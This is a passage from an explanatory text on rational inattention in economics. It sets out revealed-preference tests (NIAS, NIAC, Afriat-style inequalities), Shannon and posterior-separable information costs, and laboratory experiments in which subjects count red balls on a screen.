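for every pair of problems j and l. The tester can use these prices as the costs of the revealed structures and give every other structure an infinite cost. The agent's information is then optimal in every problem, and NIAS ensures that her actions are optimal given that information.

Dean sketches another proof, which uses chains of comparisons. The same idea gives actual costs for Dean and Neligh's experiment with red balls, which had four rewards, each a percentage chance of winning a cash prize. The accuracies come from the pooled data that Caplin and colleagues report.

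| Reward for a correct guess | Correct guesses | A cost that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.2 |
| 70 | 72% | 0.6 |
| 95 | 75% | 2.7 |

We give the least accurate information a cost of 0. With a reward of 5, people would have earned 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 more by being right 71 per cent of the time, but they didn't do it, so we set the cost of that accuracy 0.2 higher. With a reward of 40, going from 71 to 72 per cent would have earned 0.4 more, and with a reward of 70, going from 72 to 75 per cent would have earned 2.1 more. Adding these amounts gives the last column.

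With these costs, no other accuracy in the table would have done better for any reward. For the reward of 95, an accuracy of 75 per cent earns 71.25 − 2.7 = 68.55, while 72 per cent earns 68.4 − 0.6 = 67.8. Other costs would also fit. If a record violates NIAC, this method never arrives at a set of costs that fits. In the quizzes, each search must cost at least 1 more than the one before, and the third step leads back to history, so the history search would have to cost at least 3 more than itself.

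### Learning in stages

People often gather information in stages, deciding after each result whether to continue. Suppose each of the doctor's tests costs 0.1, and she repeats the test only if the first result is positive. Out of 100 patients, 24 test positive the first time, so her average cost per patient is 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.124. If the second test is as reliable as the first and its errors are independent, she should treat only the patients who test positive twice.

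The tester can describe all this as one purchase. The doctor pays 0.124 for an information structure with three signals: negative, positive then negative, and positive twice. Caplin and Dean apply this argument to any plan for learning in stages, even one whose costs depend on what the agent has already found out:

1. Every plan leads to some set of final posteriors, each with a certain probability in each state. These make up an ordinary information structure.
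2. Let K(π) be the lowest average cost of any plan that leads to π.
3. An agent with the best plan for a decision problem is then also maximising G − K, so her record satisfies NIAS and NIAC.

Learning everything at once is a special case of learning in stages, so the model with stages can also explain every record that passes the test. The two models therefore have the same implications if the tester sees only the final action.

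This argument assumes that the costs of the stages add up and that waiting doesn't reduce the final payoff. Dean warns that subtracting the cost from the payoff is a real restriction. Suppose the better information in the example with a, b and c takes so long to get that whatever the agent earns is worth a ninth less to her. The information would then be worth 10 instead of 11.25 on {a, b}, and 6.67 instead of 7.5 on {a, c}. These are the values of the worse information, so she would be indifferent between the two structures on both menus, and her choices would be optimal. Any other delay would bring the contradiction back, but the example shows that someone can violate NIAC for a sensible reason. *Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020) provides tests that allow for unknown delays, as well as for costs that combine with the payoff in other ways.

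### Can an unrestricted cost function explain anything?

Because the tester can choose any cost function, NIAC rules out nothing when there is only one decision problem. The tester can suppose that the agent's information was free and that she couldn't have got any other, so her record only has to satisfy NIAS. Caplin (2016) explains in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that the tester needs several decision problems because the theory restricts how people respond to incentives. One cost function has to fit all the problems, just as one utility function has to fit all of a shopper's purchases.

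The useful comparisons keep the states and the prior the same and change the payoffs. With two actions and two equally likely states, let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities that the agent takes the better action in states 1 and 2. Let s_1 and s_2 be the stakes, meaning how much more the better action pays than the other one in each state. If Δ is the change from one problem to another, NIAC implies that

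Δs_1 Δp_1 + Δs_2 Δp_2 ≥ 0.

If only the stakes in state 2 rise, she can't become less accurate in state 2, although she may become less accurate in state 1. In the example with a, b and c, going from {a, c} to {a, b} raises the stakes in state 2 by 10 and leaves those in state 1 unchanged. Her accuracy in state 2 falls from 3/4 to 2/3, so the left side is negative. If the stakes are the same in both states and rise together, her average accuracy can't fall. An experiment with four rewards is a fairly demanding test of this, because four different accuracies in random order would rise with the reward only one time in 24.

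Adding an action can also change how much information is worth. The agent who could always take a sure 23 learned the state only on the larger of her two menus. She earned 23 + 32.5 = 55.5 over the two menus, and would have earned 24 + 23 = 47 if she had learned the state only on the smaller one. She therefore passes the test, although her choices violated regularity. She would have failed if she had learned the state only on the smaller menu, because no cost can explain acquiring information when it is worth 1 but not acquiring the same information when it is worth 9.5.

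Many strange records still pass NIAC. Someone who never learns anything satisfies it, even if a glance at a label would have saved her £1,000, because the tester can suppose that the glance would have cost her more than that. The tester can rule this out only if she takes the same kind of glance elsewhere to save £1. NIAC also doesn't restrict how her information changes if the tester pays her a fixed bonus whatever she does, since the bonus leaves the stakes unchanged. Caplin and Dean let the cost of information depend on the prior, so NIAC places no restrictions across problems with different priors.

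Stronger assumptions about costs allow a stricter test. Caplin (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, describes three nested theories. In the strictest, payoffs don't affect people's information at all. In the next, people choose freely from a fixed set of information structures. The most permissive is costly learning. Caplin and colleagues prove that a record fits the fixed-set theory exactly when the agent couldn't have earned more in any decision problem by using her information from another. Under NIAC, a gain from such a switch in one problem can be offset by a loss in another, but here any gain is a violation.

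When people guessed about red balls for a reward of 5, they would have earned 0.2 more with the information they had for the reward of 40. They therefore fail the stricter test, and the failure is statistically significant (p < 0.01). They pass NIAC because they would have earned 1.6 less at the reward of 40 with the information they had for the reward of 5. Caplin and colleagues report the same pattern for a machine-learning algorithm that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its predictions satisfy NIAS and NIAC but fail the stricter test.

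## What can choices reveal about the cost of information?

When a record of choices passes NIAC, many different cost functions usually explain it. A tester can still use the choices to calculate a range for how much more one information structure costs than another.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the agent faces two of the earlier menus, with two equally likely states. This time she takes the better action three-quarters of the time in problem A, where accuracy is worth more, and two-thirds of the time in problem B. Let π_A and π_B be the information structures that her choices reveal.

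| Problem | Payoffs of the two actions (state 1, state 2) | Gross payoff with π_A | Gross payoff with π_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) and (0, 20) | 11.25 | 10 |
| B | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 7.5 | 6.67 |

In problem A the extra accuracy was worth 1.25 and she acquired it, so it can't have cost more than that. In problem B it was worth 0.83 and she did without it, so it can't have cost less. Caplin and Dean derive such limits for any two problems. The extra cost of π_A over π_B can't exceed the gross payoff it adds in the problem where she used π_A, and it can't be less than the gross payoff it would have added in the problem where she used π_B.

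The extra accuracy therefore costs between 0.83 and 1.25, in the same units as the payoffs.

With more problems, the tester can often narrow the range by using intermediate steps. In Dean and Neligh's experiment with red balls, comparing only the smallest and largest rewards, 5 and 95, puts the cost of going from 67 to 75 per cent accuracy between 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 and 95 × 0.08 = 7.6. Adding up the limits for each step between the four rewards gives a much narrower range.

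| Rise in accuracy | Costs at least | Costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 67% to 71% | 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 | 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 |
| 71% to 72% | 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 | 70 × 0.01 = 0.7 |
| 72% to 75% | 70 × 0.03 = 2.1 | 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 |
| 67% to 75% | 2.7 | 5.15 |

These are limits on differences in cost. To get limits on the cost itself, the tester has to assume that learning nothing is free. A guess is right half the time, so at the reward of 5, being right 67 per cent of the time was worth 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 more than guessing and can't have cost more than that. An accuracy of 75 per cent then costs between 2.7 and 6.

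Testing rewards that are closer together narrows the range of possible costs. Suppose a tester raises the reward gradually from 0 to 10, and the agent's accuracy rises steadily from 50 to 75 per cent. The agent makes each small gain in accuracy when the reward is just high enough to cover the cost of that gain. The average reward during the rise is 5, so the whole gain costs 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) recovers costs by balancing marginal cost against marginal benefit in this way. *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) shows how to estimate the cost from choices without assuming a particular formula for it.

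Choices reveal only a lower limit on the cost of information that the agent never uses. Perfect information would have been worth 15 in problem A, 3.75 more than π_A was worth. Because the agent used π_A instead, perfect information must cost at least 3.75 more than π_A, but there is no upper limit on its cost, and it may be impossible to get.

### Properties that no record can refute

Economists usually assume three things about the cost of information:

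- A more informative structure costs at least as much as a less informative one.
- The agent can toss a coin to decide which of two structures to use, and this costs no more on average than the average of their costs.
- Learning nothing is free.

Caplin and Dean prove that no record of choices can refute these three assumptions, because if any cost function explains the choices, then one that satisfies all three does too. They compare this to Afriat's theorem, under which no finite record of purchases at fixed prices can refute concave utility.

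The reason is also similar. A shopper who dislikes mixtures never buys one, so her purchases don't reveal the dislike. Likewise, if a vague report cost more than a detailed one that included everything in it, nobody would need to buy the vague one, so people's choices wouldn't reveal its higher price. The assumptions can still be false. For example, someone who can choose only from a few fixed signals may be unable to learn a little less for a little less money.

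Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) give a formula for a cost function with all three properties. Let R_j be the revealed information structure in problem A_j, and let k_j be a cost for it that fits the record. The cost of any structure π is then

K(π) = max over j of [k_j + G(A_j, π) − G(A_j, R_j)].

Each bracket is the lowest cost of π at which the agent would have had no reason to switch to it from the structure she used in problem j. A more informative structure is worth at least as much in every problem, so each of its brackets is at least as high. If she tosses a coin between two structures, each bracket becomes the average of its values for the two, and the maximum of these averages can't exceed the average of the two maximums. The tester can also subtract a constant from every cost so that an uninformative structure costs nothing.

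For problems A and B, suppose the extra accuracy costs 1. The formula then gives a cost of 0 for ignorance, 0.25 for π_B, 1.25 for π_A and 5 for perfect information. Given the first two properties' starting values of k, these are the lowest costs at which her choices are optimal. At these costs, she is indifferent in problem A between π_A, perfect information and no information.

Some choices are inconsistent with the slightly stronger assumption that more information always costs strictly more. Caplin and Dean show that some records pass NIAS and NIAC but don't fit any cost function that satisfies this assumption. For example, an agent who was right only two-thirds of the time in problem A could have earned just as much by learning nothing, so she should have done without her information if it cost anything.

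### Back to Afriat's inequalities

NIAC and GARP both rule out cycles, and a version of Afriat's theorem for non-linear budgets explains how they are related. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, describe the budget at purchase t by a continuous function g_t that rises with the quantities. The shopper can afford a bundle x if g_t(x) ≤ 0, and the bundle she buys, x_t, uses up the budget, so g_t(x_t) = 0. With ordinary prices, g_t(x) is just the extra cost p_t·(x − x_t). Forges and Minelli prove that these statements are equivalent:

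1. Some continuous, locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP, where x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if g_t(x_s) ≤ 0, and strictly if g_t(x_s) < 0.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t g_t(x_s) for every pair of purchases.

The hard step in Afriat's theorem, deriving the numbers u_t and λ_t from GARP, uses only a table of extra costs. These costs don't have to come from fixed prices, so the values of g_t can replace them. The utility function is again a minimum, U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t g_t(x)].

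Concavity is no longer on the list, because the brackets in this formula need not be linear. As with the hamper of bread and cheese, a record may fit some utility function but no concave one. Forges and Minelli show how to test for concavity when the budget has a smooth edge and any mixture of two affordable bundles is also affordable. The tester replaces each curved budget with the straight line that touches it at the chosen bundle, then checks GARP.

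Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy connect this theorem to information by swapping what is known and what is unknown. With a shopper, the tester knows the budgets and looks for a utility function. With an inattentive agent, the tester knows what information is worth in each problem and looks for its cost. Information structures take the place of bundles, and "more informative" takes the place of "more of every good". The inequalities become

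k_l ≥ k_j + λ_j [G(A_j, R_l) − G(A_j, R_j)]

for every pair of problems j and l. If every λ equals 1, these are the inequalities that Caplin and Dean's shadow prices satisfy, so they have a solution exactly when NIAC holds. NIAC is therefore the Afriat system with every multiplier fixed at one, which means that a unit of payoff justifies the same spending on information in every problem.

If the λs can vary, the test becomes a form of GARP. Suppose R_l would have been worth at least as much as R_j in problem j, but the agent didn't use it. Then R_l must cost at least as much as R_j. A record fails the test only if comparisons like this form a cycle and at least one of them is strict.

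The agent who had better information where it was worth less fails NIAC but passes this weaker test. The tester can give her a λ of 1 on the menu where she was less accurate and 1.5 on the other, as if payoffs mattered more to her there. The student with the three quizzes fails even the weaker test, because each search would still have to cost more than the one before, and the first more than the last, which is impossible.

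The weaker test also reveals less about costs. It can show only which structures cost more than others, because any transformation of the costs that preserves their order fits equally well. For problems A and B, the tester would learn that π_A costs more than π_B but could no longer derive the range from 0.83 to 1.25.

### When the cost is a delay

NIAC assumes that getting information subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's utility. Chambers and colleagues drop this assumption, and one of their cases is an agent who must wait for information. As we saw, a delay that takes a ninth of her payoff would make her indifferent between the better and the worse information in both problem A and problem B. Her choices in these problems therefore fit such a delay as well as they fit an additive cost of about 1.

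Suppose gathering information delays the decision maker's payoff by an unknown amount of time. If she chooses her information optimally, her payoff in each problem, after discounting for the delay, must be at least what it would have been with the next problem's information. Multiplying these inequalities around a cycle of problems, instead of adding them, cancels the unknown discount factors. If all payoffs are positive, the product of her payoffs before discounting must therefore be at least the product of what she would have earned using the next problem's information in each problem.

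To tell the two explanations apart, the tester could add a bonus of 100 to every payoff. With an additive cost, her information shouldn't change. With the delay, π_A would leave her 8/9 of 111.25 in problem A, or about 99 on the scale where π_B leaves her 110, so she would switch to π_B, the worse information. A tester who allows for delays avoids failing people for valuing their time, but can no longer predict that a flat bonus will leave their information unchanged.

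The tester could instead assume only that the agent prefers a higher payoff when her information is the same. The student still fails, because her choices imply a cycle of strict preferences. In quiz 1 she chose a score of 7 with a history search over a score of 8 with a geography search, so she must strictly prefer 7 with history to 7 with geography, which is what she got in quiz 2. By the same reasoning, she prefers 7 with geography to 7 with science, and 7 with science to 7 with history. But this more general test does not measure the cost of a search in units of payoff.

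### Shannon cost

Most applied work goes the other way and assumes a specific cost function. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) points out that this is harder than specifying a utility or production function, because information costs apply to abstract experiments and not to familiar goods. The usual choice comes from Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy. For beliefs γ it is

H(γ) = −Σ_ω γ(ω) ln γ(ω).

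Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain, about 0.33 for someone who is 90 per cent sure which of two states is true, and 0.69 for someone who thinks both equally likely. The Shannon cost of an information structure is the expected fall in entropy times κ, a positive number that sets the cost per unit of entropy reduction.

Matějka and McKay showed that an agent with this cost chooses according to the formula

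P(a|ω) = P(a) e^{U(a,ω)/κ} / Σ_b P(b) e^{U(b,ω)/κ}.

Here P(a) is how often she takes action a across all the states, which is part of her optimal plan. The formula holds because, at the optimum, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another in any state, so U(a, ω) − κ ln[P(a|ω)/P(a)] must be the same for every action she takes in that state. If all the actions look equally good beforehand, the P(a) terms cancel and leave the multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choice. Listing the same option twice raises its total share in the ordinary logit, but not for an inattentive agent with Shannon cost, who treats the duplicates as one option.

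The formula is far more restrictive than NIAC. In problem B, the agent was twice as likely to take the right action as the wrong one in each state, so e^{10/κ} = 2 and κ is about 14.4. In problem A, she took each action half the time overall, and the right one three times as often as the wrong one in each state. The formula then requires κ to be 9.1 in state 1, where the right action is worth 10 more, but 18.2 in state 2, where it is worth 20 more. Her choices in problem A alone therefore rule out Shannon cost, although they pass NIAC.

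With κ at 14.4, an agent who followed the formula would take the right action 95 per cent of the time in state 2 of problem A, but only 29 per cent of the time in state 1. Mistakes in state 2 lose her twice as much, so she takes the action that is right in state 1 only when she has strong evidence for that state. Once κ is above about 20.8, she learns nothing and always takes the action that pays 20. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) credits later work by Caplin, Dean and Leahy with the conditions that determine which options an agent with Shannon cost never chooses.

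Because κ is the only unknown, one observation can determine how often the agent will be right at every other reward. An agent who is right two-thirds of the time for a reward of 10 must be right 80 per cent of the time for 20 and 94 per cent for 40.

Shannon cost also makes every pair of states equally hard to tell apart. Someone guessing whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls are red should do no worse than someone guessing between 10 and 90, if the rewards are the same. Caplin, Dean and Leahy call this property invariance under compression. If a tester splits one state into two, and every action pays the same in both as it did before, the person's choices shouldn't change, because only the probabilities of the payoffs matter. They use this property to single out Shannon cost from a broader class of cost functions, and note that real behaviour often violates it.

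### Giving each belief its own price

The broader class keeps the structure of Shannon cost but replaces entropy with any concave measure of uncertainty H:

K(π) = H(prior) − the average of H(posterior).

Economists call such costs posterior-separable because each posterior adds its own amount to the total, regardless of the other posteriors. With these costs, some states can be harder to tell apart than others, and accuracy can respond more slowly to rewards.

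Denti's test for these costs strengthens NIAC. Under NIAC, the tester may swap only whole information structures between problems. If each posterior has its own cost, the tester may also swap individual posteriors, as long as the average belief in each problem still equals the prior. These swaps leave total cost unchanged, so they must not raise total gross payoff. Here is a record of 120 rounds in each of two problems, with equally likely states and the same reward for a correct guess in both states.

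| Reward | Rounds | Chance of state 1, given her guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 1 |
| 20 | 90 | 1/3 |

She is right 70 per cent of the time for the smaller reward and 75 per cent for the larger, so she passes NIAC. We can swap twelve rounds with the posterior 1/3 from the larger-reward problem for one round with 0.7 and eleven with 0.3 from the smaller-reward problem, because the average belief in both groups is 1/3. In each swapped round, she becomes 70 per cent sure instead of 67 per cent when the reward is 20, and 67 per cent sure instead of 70 per cent when it is 10. She gains 8 in the first problem and loses 4 in the second, a net gain of 4, so her record doesn't fit any posterior-separable cost. Under such a cost, when the rewards are the same in both states, raising them must leave both of her posteriors at least as extreme, which is a stricter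 condition than leaving her average accuracy at least as high.

Denti shows that one linear programme can check every swap in a finite record. Denti also constructs a score between 0 and 1 that measures how close a failing record comes to passing, in the spirit of the Afriat index.

*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) offers another way to test such costs, by giving people a free signal as well. It shows that, for a class of posterior-separable costs and two equally likely states, an agent should almost always rely on either the free signal or one she acquires herself, but not both. If the free signal is poor, she ignores it and acquires a better one. Once the free signal is accurate enough, she follows it and acquires no information of her own.

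A further restriction is that H is the same for every prior, as it is with Shannon cost. Caplin, Dean and Leahy call costs that meet this restriction uniformly posterior-separable. Suppose an agent with Shannon cost ends up two-thirds sure of one state or the other in problem B when the states are equally likely. If the prior for state 1 rises to 60 per cent, she should still end up two-thirds sure of one of them, but 80 per cent of the time it will be state 1. If the prior rises to 70 per cent, she should learn nothing.

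This restriction can have odd consequences. Denti shows that if someone learns the state for certain when both states are equally likely, she must also do so when the stakes are slightly higher, even if she was almost sure of the state beforehand. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, find that costs based on posteriors are often inconsistent with a model in which people pay for the experiment itself. Under Shannon cost, a test that is right 75 per cent of the time costs about 24 times as much when the states are equally likely as when one of them has a prior of 99 per cent, although a laboratory would charge the doctor the same fee in both cases.

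Other recent work changes the form of the cost or the data. Bordoli and Iijima (2025) characterise convex costs that need not be posterior-separable, to accommodate recent experiments. de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, use the preferences people have between menus before they learn anything. One of their two conditions is that every menu has an equivalent action, which the agent values as much as the menu and which adds nothing to the menu's value when included in it. For problem B and a κ of 14.4, a sure payment of 5.85 is such an action. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to a posterior-separable cost with a mild smoothness property.

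Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, test a narrower class of costs for problems in which only the expected value of the state matters, as it does for a risk-neutral investor valuing a share. In this class, the cost of information also depends only on expected values. Suppose the share is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100. Learning whether it is worth exactly 50 leaves the expected value at 50 either way, so this information must be free, whereas its Shannon cost would be 0.64κ. The test is stricter than Denti's because it lets the tester swap beliefs based only on their expected values, within limits set by the prior. With only two states, the expected value determines the whole belief, so the narrower class adds no restriction.

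### When the tester knows the cost but not the payoffs

Even an exact cost function may be of little help in predicting choices. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that if the tester knows the cost but can choose the utilities freely, choices from a single menu provide essentially no test of whether the agent is optimising. For any feasible pattern of choice, some utilities make an arbitrarily close pattern optimal.

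For example, the record from problem A ruled out Shannon cost when the payoffs were known to be 10 and 20. But a tester who doesn't know the payoffs can fit the formula to the same record perfectly by setting κ to 14.4 and assuming the right action is worth about 15.8 more than the wrong one in both states.

Several menus together can refute the cost function, because the utilities have to stay the same. Lipnowski and Ravid show that for a class of smooth cost functions, choices from the largest menu often determine what the agent must do on every smaller one. Suppose an agent makes these choices, again with two equally likely states:

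| Menu | | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | In state 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| a and b | Overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| a, b and c | In state 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a, b and c | Overall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On the smaller menu, she chooses option a 1.5 times as often in state 1 as she does overall, and option b 0.5 times as often. The ratio of these two numbers is 3, and under Shannon cost it must equal e^{[U(a,1) − U(b,1)]/κ}. On the larger menu, the numbers are 1.5 and 0.75, so the ratio is 2. If κ is the same for both menus, the same utilities can't produce both ratios, so the tester can reject Shannon cost without knowing the payoffs or the value of κ.

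Lipnowski and Ravid's general test links each menu to every action the agent takes from it. Each closed loop of links, such as a to the smaller menu to b to the larger menu and back to a, gives equations that the choices must satisfy. It is enough to check a small set of loops.

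## Do people pass the tests built for costly information?

To test NIAS and NIAC, an experimenter must know the state, the prior and the payoffs, and observe people facing the same decision many times. Caplin and Dean used a task that allows this. The subject looks at a screen of 100 red and blue balls, and the state is the number of red ones. She knows beforehand how likely each number is and what each action would pay in each case. She looks for as long as she likes, then chooses an action.

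There is no time limit and no fee for looking, so only the effort of counting keeps the subject from knowing the state. A few subjects count very precisely, but most don't. Each subject usually faces the same decision problem at least 50 times, with the balls in new positions each time. Among the rounds with a given state, the share in which she takes an action estimates the probability that she takes it in that state. At the end, the experimenter picks one question at random and pays her for it.

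### The first three experiments

Caplin and Dean's 2014 working paper reports three experiments with students at New York University, each of whom took part in only one.

In the first experiment, the screen was equally likely to show 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct guess paid $2, $10, $20 or $30. People guessed correctly 62 per cent of the time for $2 and 77 per cent of the time for $30. With this design, NIAS requires only that people be right at least half the time for each prize, and NIAC requires that accuracy never fall as the prize rises. The pooled choices satisfied both. A fixed signal can't account for the rise in accuracy, because the best guess after any signal is the same whatever the prize.

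The second experiment used menus that can lead a rationally inattentive person to violate regularity. Action a paid 23 in both states, while action b paid 21 in state 1 and 25 in state 2. Some menus also included action c, which paid much more in state 1 than in state 2.

| Menu | Chose b in state 1 | Chose b in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 17% | 23% |
| a, b, and c paying 30 or 10 | 15% | 31% |
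| a, b, and c paying 35 or 5 | 12% | 33% |
| a, b, and c paying 40 or 0 | 13% | 39% |

Adding c made people choose b more often in state 2, where b is the best action, but not in state 1, as one would expect if c gave them a reason to look more carefully. The pooled data violate regularity even if one ignores the state, since b's overall share rose from 20 to 26 per cent between the first menu and the last. Individually, 51 per cent of subjects showed a significant violation of the predicted kind.

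The third experiment had four equally likely states, with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. One action was right for 29 and 69, and the other for 31 and 71. Caplin and Dean varied the reward for a correct choice. In one problem it was $10 in every state, and in another it was only $1 when there were 29 or 31 red balls. In those two states, people chose correctly 75 per cent of the time for $10 and 64 per cent for $1. NIAC implied six comparisons between problems, and in the pooled data all went in the predicted direction, three of them significantly.

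Most individuals showed no statistically significant violation of either condition:

| Experiment | Subjects | No significant NIAS violation | No significant NIAC violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising prize | 46 | 98% | 83% |
| Added action | 45 | 91% | 65% |
| Four states | 24 | 92% | 79% |

Caplin and Dean also compared their subjects with simulated people whose choice probabilities they drew at random for each problem and state. They calculated what each person lost by using her information badly, and what she could have gained by reassigning it among the problems. In the first experiment, the real subjects' losses were small, and their distribution differed from the simulated one at the 0.01 per cent level for both conditions. A simulated person would satisfy both conditions only one time in 384, because she has a 1/2 chance of satisfying NIAS for each of the four prizes and a 1/24 chance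 of having her four accuracies in the right order.

### New subjects and new problems

Dean and Neligh published their experiments in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023. The 2018 version of the paper describes four experiments. Two resemble the earlier ones, but Dean and Neligh ran them in 2016 and 2017, after the 2014 paper. The other two include sessions from 2012 and 2013, but they vary the prior and the number of states in ways that the three experiments above did not. The results below therefore come from different choices than those above.

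Where the size of the payoffs mattered, Dean and Neligh paid subjects in percentage points of a chance to win a fixed prize. A person may value $20 less than twice as much as $10, but under expected utility a 20 per cent chance of a prize is worth exactly twice as much as a 10 per cent chance.

In the first experiment, 28 subjects chose between a sure 50 points and an action b that paid slightly more than 50 in state 2 and less in state 1. Adding an action that paid 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2 raised b's share of choices from 28 to 56 per cent in state 2 (p < 0.01), but only from 5 to 7 per cent in state 1. The effect is larger than in the 2014 experiment, but only seven subjects saw each of the four versions of b. Two menus allow just one NIAC comparison per person, and two of the 28 subjects violated the condition significantly.

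In the second experiment, which offered rewards of 5, 40, 70 and 95 points, pooled accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent. Of its 52 subjects, 81 per cent showed no significant violation of either condition, 17 per cent violated only NIAC and 2 per cent only NIAS.

Tiredness or boredom may explain some of the failures. Each subject did all 50 rounds for one reward before going on to the next, and people were most accurate in their first block. Someone who started with the smallest reward could therefore seem to try hardest for it. When Dean and Neligh dropped each subject's first block, the share without a significant violation rose to 88 per cent. But this left only three rewards per person, and so fewer chances to fail.

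The third experiment tested NIAS more severely by varying the prior. Fifty-four subjects guessed whether there were 47 or 53 red balls for $10, and the prior probability of state 1 was 50, 60, 75 or 85 per cent. As with the two boxes, NIAS is harder to satisfy when one state is more likely than the other.

| Prior for state 1 | Bet on state 1 when it was true | Minimum that NIAS requires | Subjects with a significant violation |
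|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 29% | 0% |
| 60% | 88% | 39% | 2% |
| 75% | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| 85% | 91% | 91% | 11% |

Dean and Neligh conclude that any base-rate neglect was too weak to cause many violations. The last row is borderline, however. With a prior of 85 per cent, people who bet on the rarer state were right only about half the time. As a group, the subjects guessed correctly in about 85 per cent of these rounds, which they could have matched by betting on state 1 every time without looking at the screen.

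### How hard are these tests to pass?

NIAS and NIAC are conditions on a person's true choice probabilities, but the experimenter sees only a sample. *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) therefore distinguishes a demanding test, which a person passes only if the data rule out a violation, from a lenient one, which a person fails only if the data establish a violation. Someone whose accuracy rises with the reward by an amount small enough to be chance fails the demanding test and passes the lenient one. Dean and Neligh mostly use the demanding test for pooled data, where they have thousands of choices, and the lenient one for individuals.

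With 50 rounds per reward, the lenient version can easily miss a real fall in accuracy. If someone's true accuracy is 70 per cent, the standard error of her estimated accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points. If her true accuracy fell from 75 per cent at the smallest reward to 67 per cent at the largest, the reverse of what people did on average, a comparison of the two at the 5 per cent level would detect the fall only about one time in seven.

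A tester who relied on the raw estimates alone would reject many people who satisfy NIAC. Someone whose true accuracy is 71 per cent for a reward of 40 and 72 per cent for a reward of 70 would appear less accurate at the higher reward in about four experiments out of ten.

A subject who ignores the screen and tosses a coin in every round will pass both conditions, unlike Caplin and Dean's simulated people, whose behaviour varied erratically between problems. When Dean and Neligh fitted several models to each subject in the incentives experiment, a model of someone who learns nothing fitted best for 29 per cent of them. So the 81 per cent who passed probably include some people who were hardly trying.

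The pooled results are more convincing. People choosing by coin toss wouldn't produce a rise from 67 to 75 per cent, and the difference between the smallest and largest rewards is significant at the 0.1 per cent level. The steps in between are less certain, with Caplin and colleagues reporting p-values of 0.33 for the step from 40 to 70 and 0.11 for the step from 70 to 95 in the March 2026 version of *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. Pooling can also hide individuals who respond the wrong way, and 17 per cent of these subjects did so to a statistically significant degree.

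More rounds would reduce the sampling error but also tire people out. With more varied decision problems, the conditions would rule out more patterns of behaviour. Dean and Neligh call the incentives experiment undemanding, because with two equally likely states and two actions NIAC only requires that accuracy not fall as incentives rise. The 81 per cent figure shows that most people don't grossly violate the theory in a simple task, but it is much weaker evidence that they choose their information optimally.

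### Where Shannon cost goes wrong

Shannon cost makes much more specific predictions than NIAC, and Dean and Neligh's subjects violated two of them. The first is that accuracy should rise with the reward r so that the odds of a correct guess are e^{r/κ}, with the same κ at every reward. The third column below gives the κ that fits each reward by itself, and the last column uses the κ from the reward of 40 to predict the results at the other rewards.

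| Reward | Correct guesses | κ that fits | Predicted from the reward of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 53% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% | 74 | 83% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | 89% |

A single κ should fit all four rows, but people responded much too weakly to the reward.

Pooling subjects could produce this pattern even if everyone had a Shannon cost. If half the subjects found counting almost effortless and the other half found it nearly impossible, pooled accuracy would be close to 75 per cent at every reward. Dean and Neligh therefore repeated the test person by person. Out of 221 comparisons between two rewards, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than a Shannon cost predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8. Leaving out the people who had violated NIAS or NIAC made little difference.

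The second failure concerns similar states. In the fourth experiment, 23 subjects judged whether more than 50 balls were red, with between 8 and 20 possible counts. Every correct answer paid the same, so under Shannon cost people should have been equally accurate for 51 red balls and for 60. Instead, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50. This failure may depend on the task. The 2017 version of the paper includes a variant with letters instead of balls, where no two states are naturally more alike than any others, and Dean and Neligh found that equal accuracy was a reasonable approximation in that variant.

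A third prediction did somewhat better. Under Shannon cost, a change in the prior should either leave a person's posteriors unchanged or stop her learning altogether. Dean and Neligh used each subject's choices at the 50 per cent prior to predict at which priors she should stop learning. At the 75 per cent prior, 46 per cent of those who should clearly have stopped did so, compared with 10 per cent of those who should clearly have continued. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of those who should have stopped still chose both actions. Among those who should have continued, posteriors mostly stayed about the same, as predicted.

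Dean and Neligh then looked for costs that fit better. For the incentives experiment, the cost has to grow with roughly the fourth power of the fall in entropy, so it is low for a little accuracy but rises quickly as accuracy improves. For the experiment with many states, they added a cost for telling neighbouring numbers apart, an idea from Hébert and Woodford. Posterior-separable costs can accommodate both changes in some form, but *Attention and Social Learning* notes that Denti found violations of even this broader class in Dean and Neligh's data.

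### An online experiment with a free second opinion

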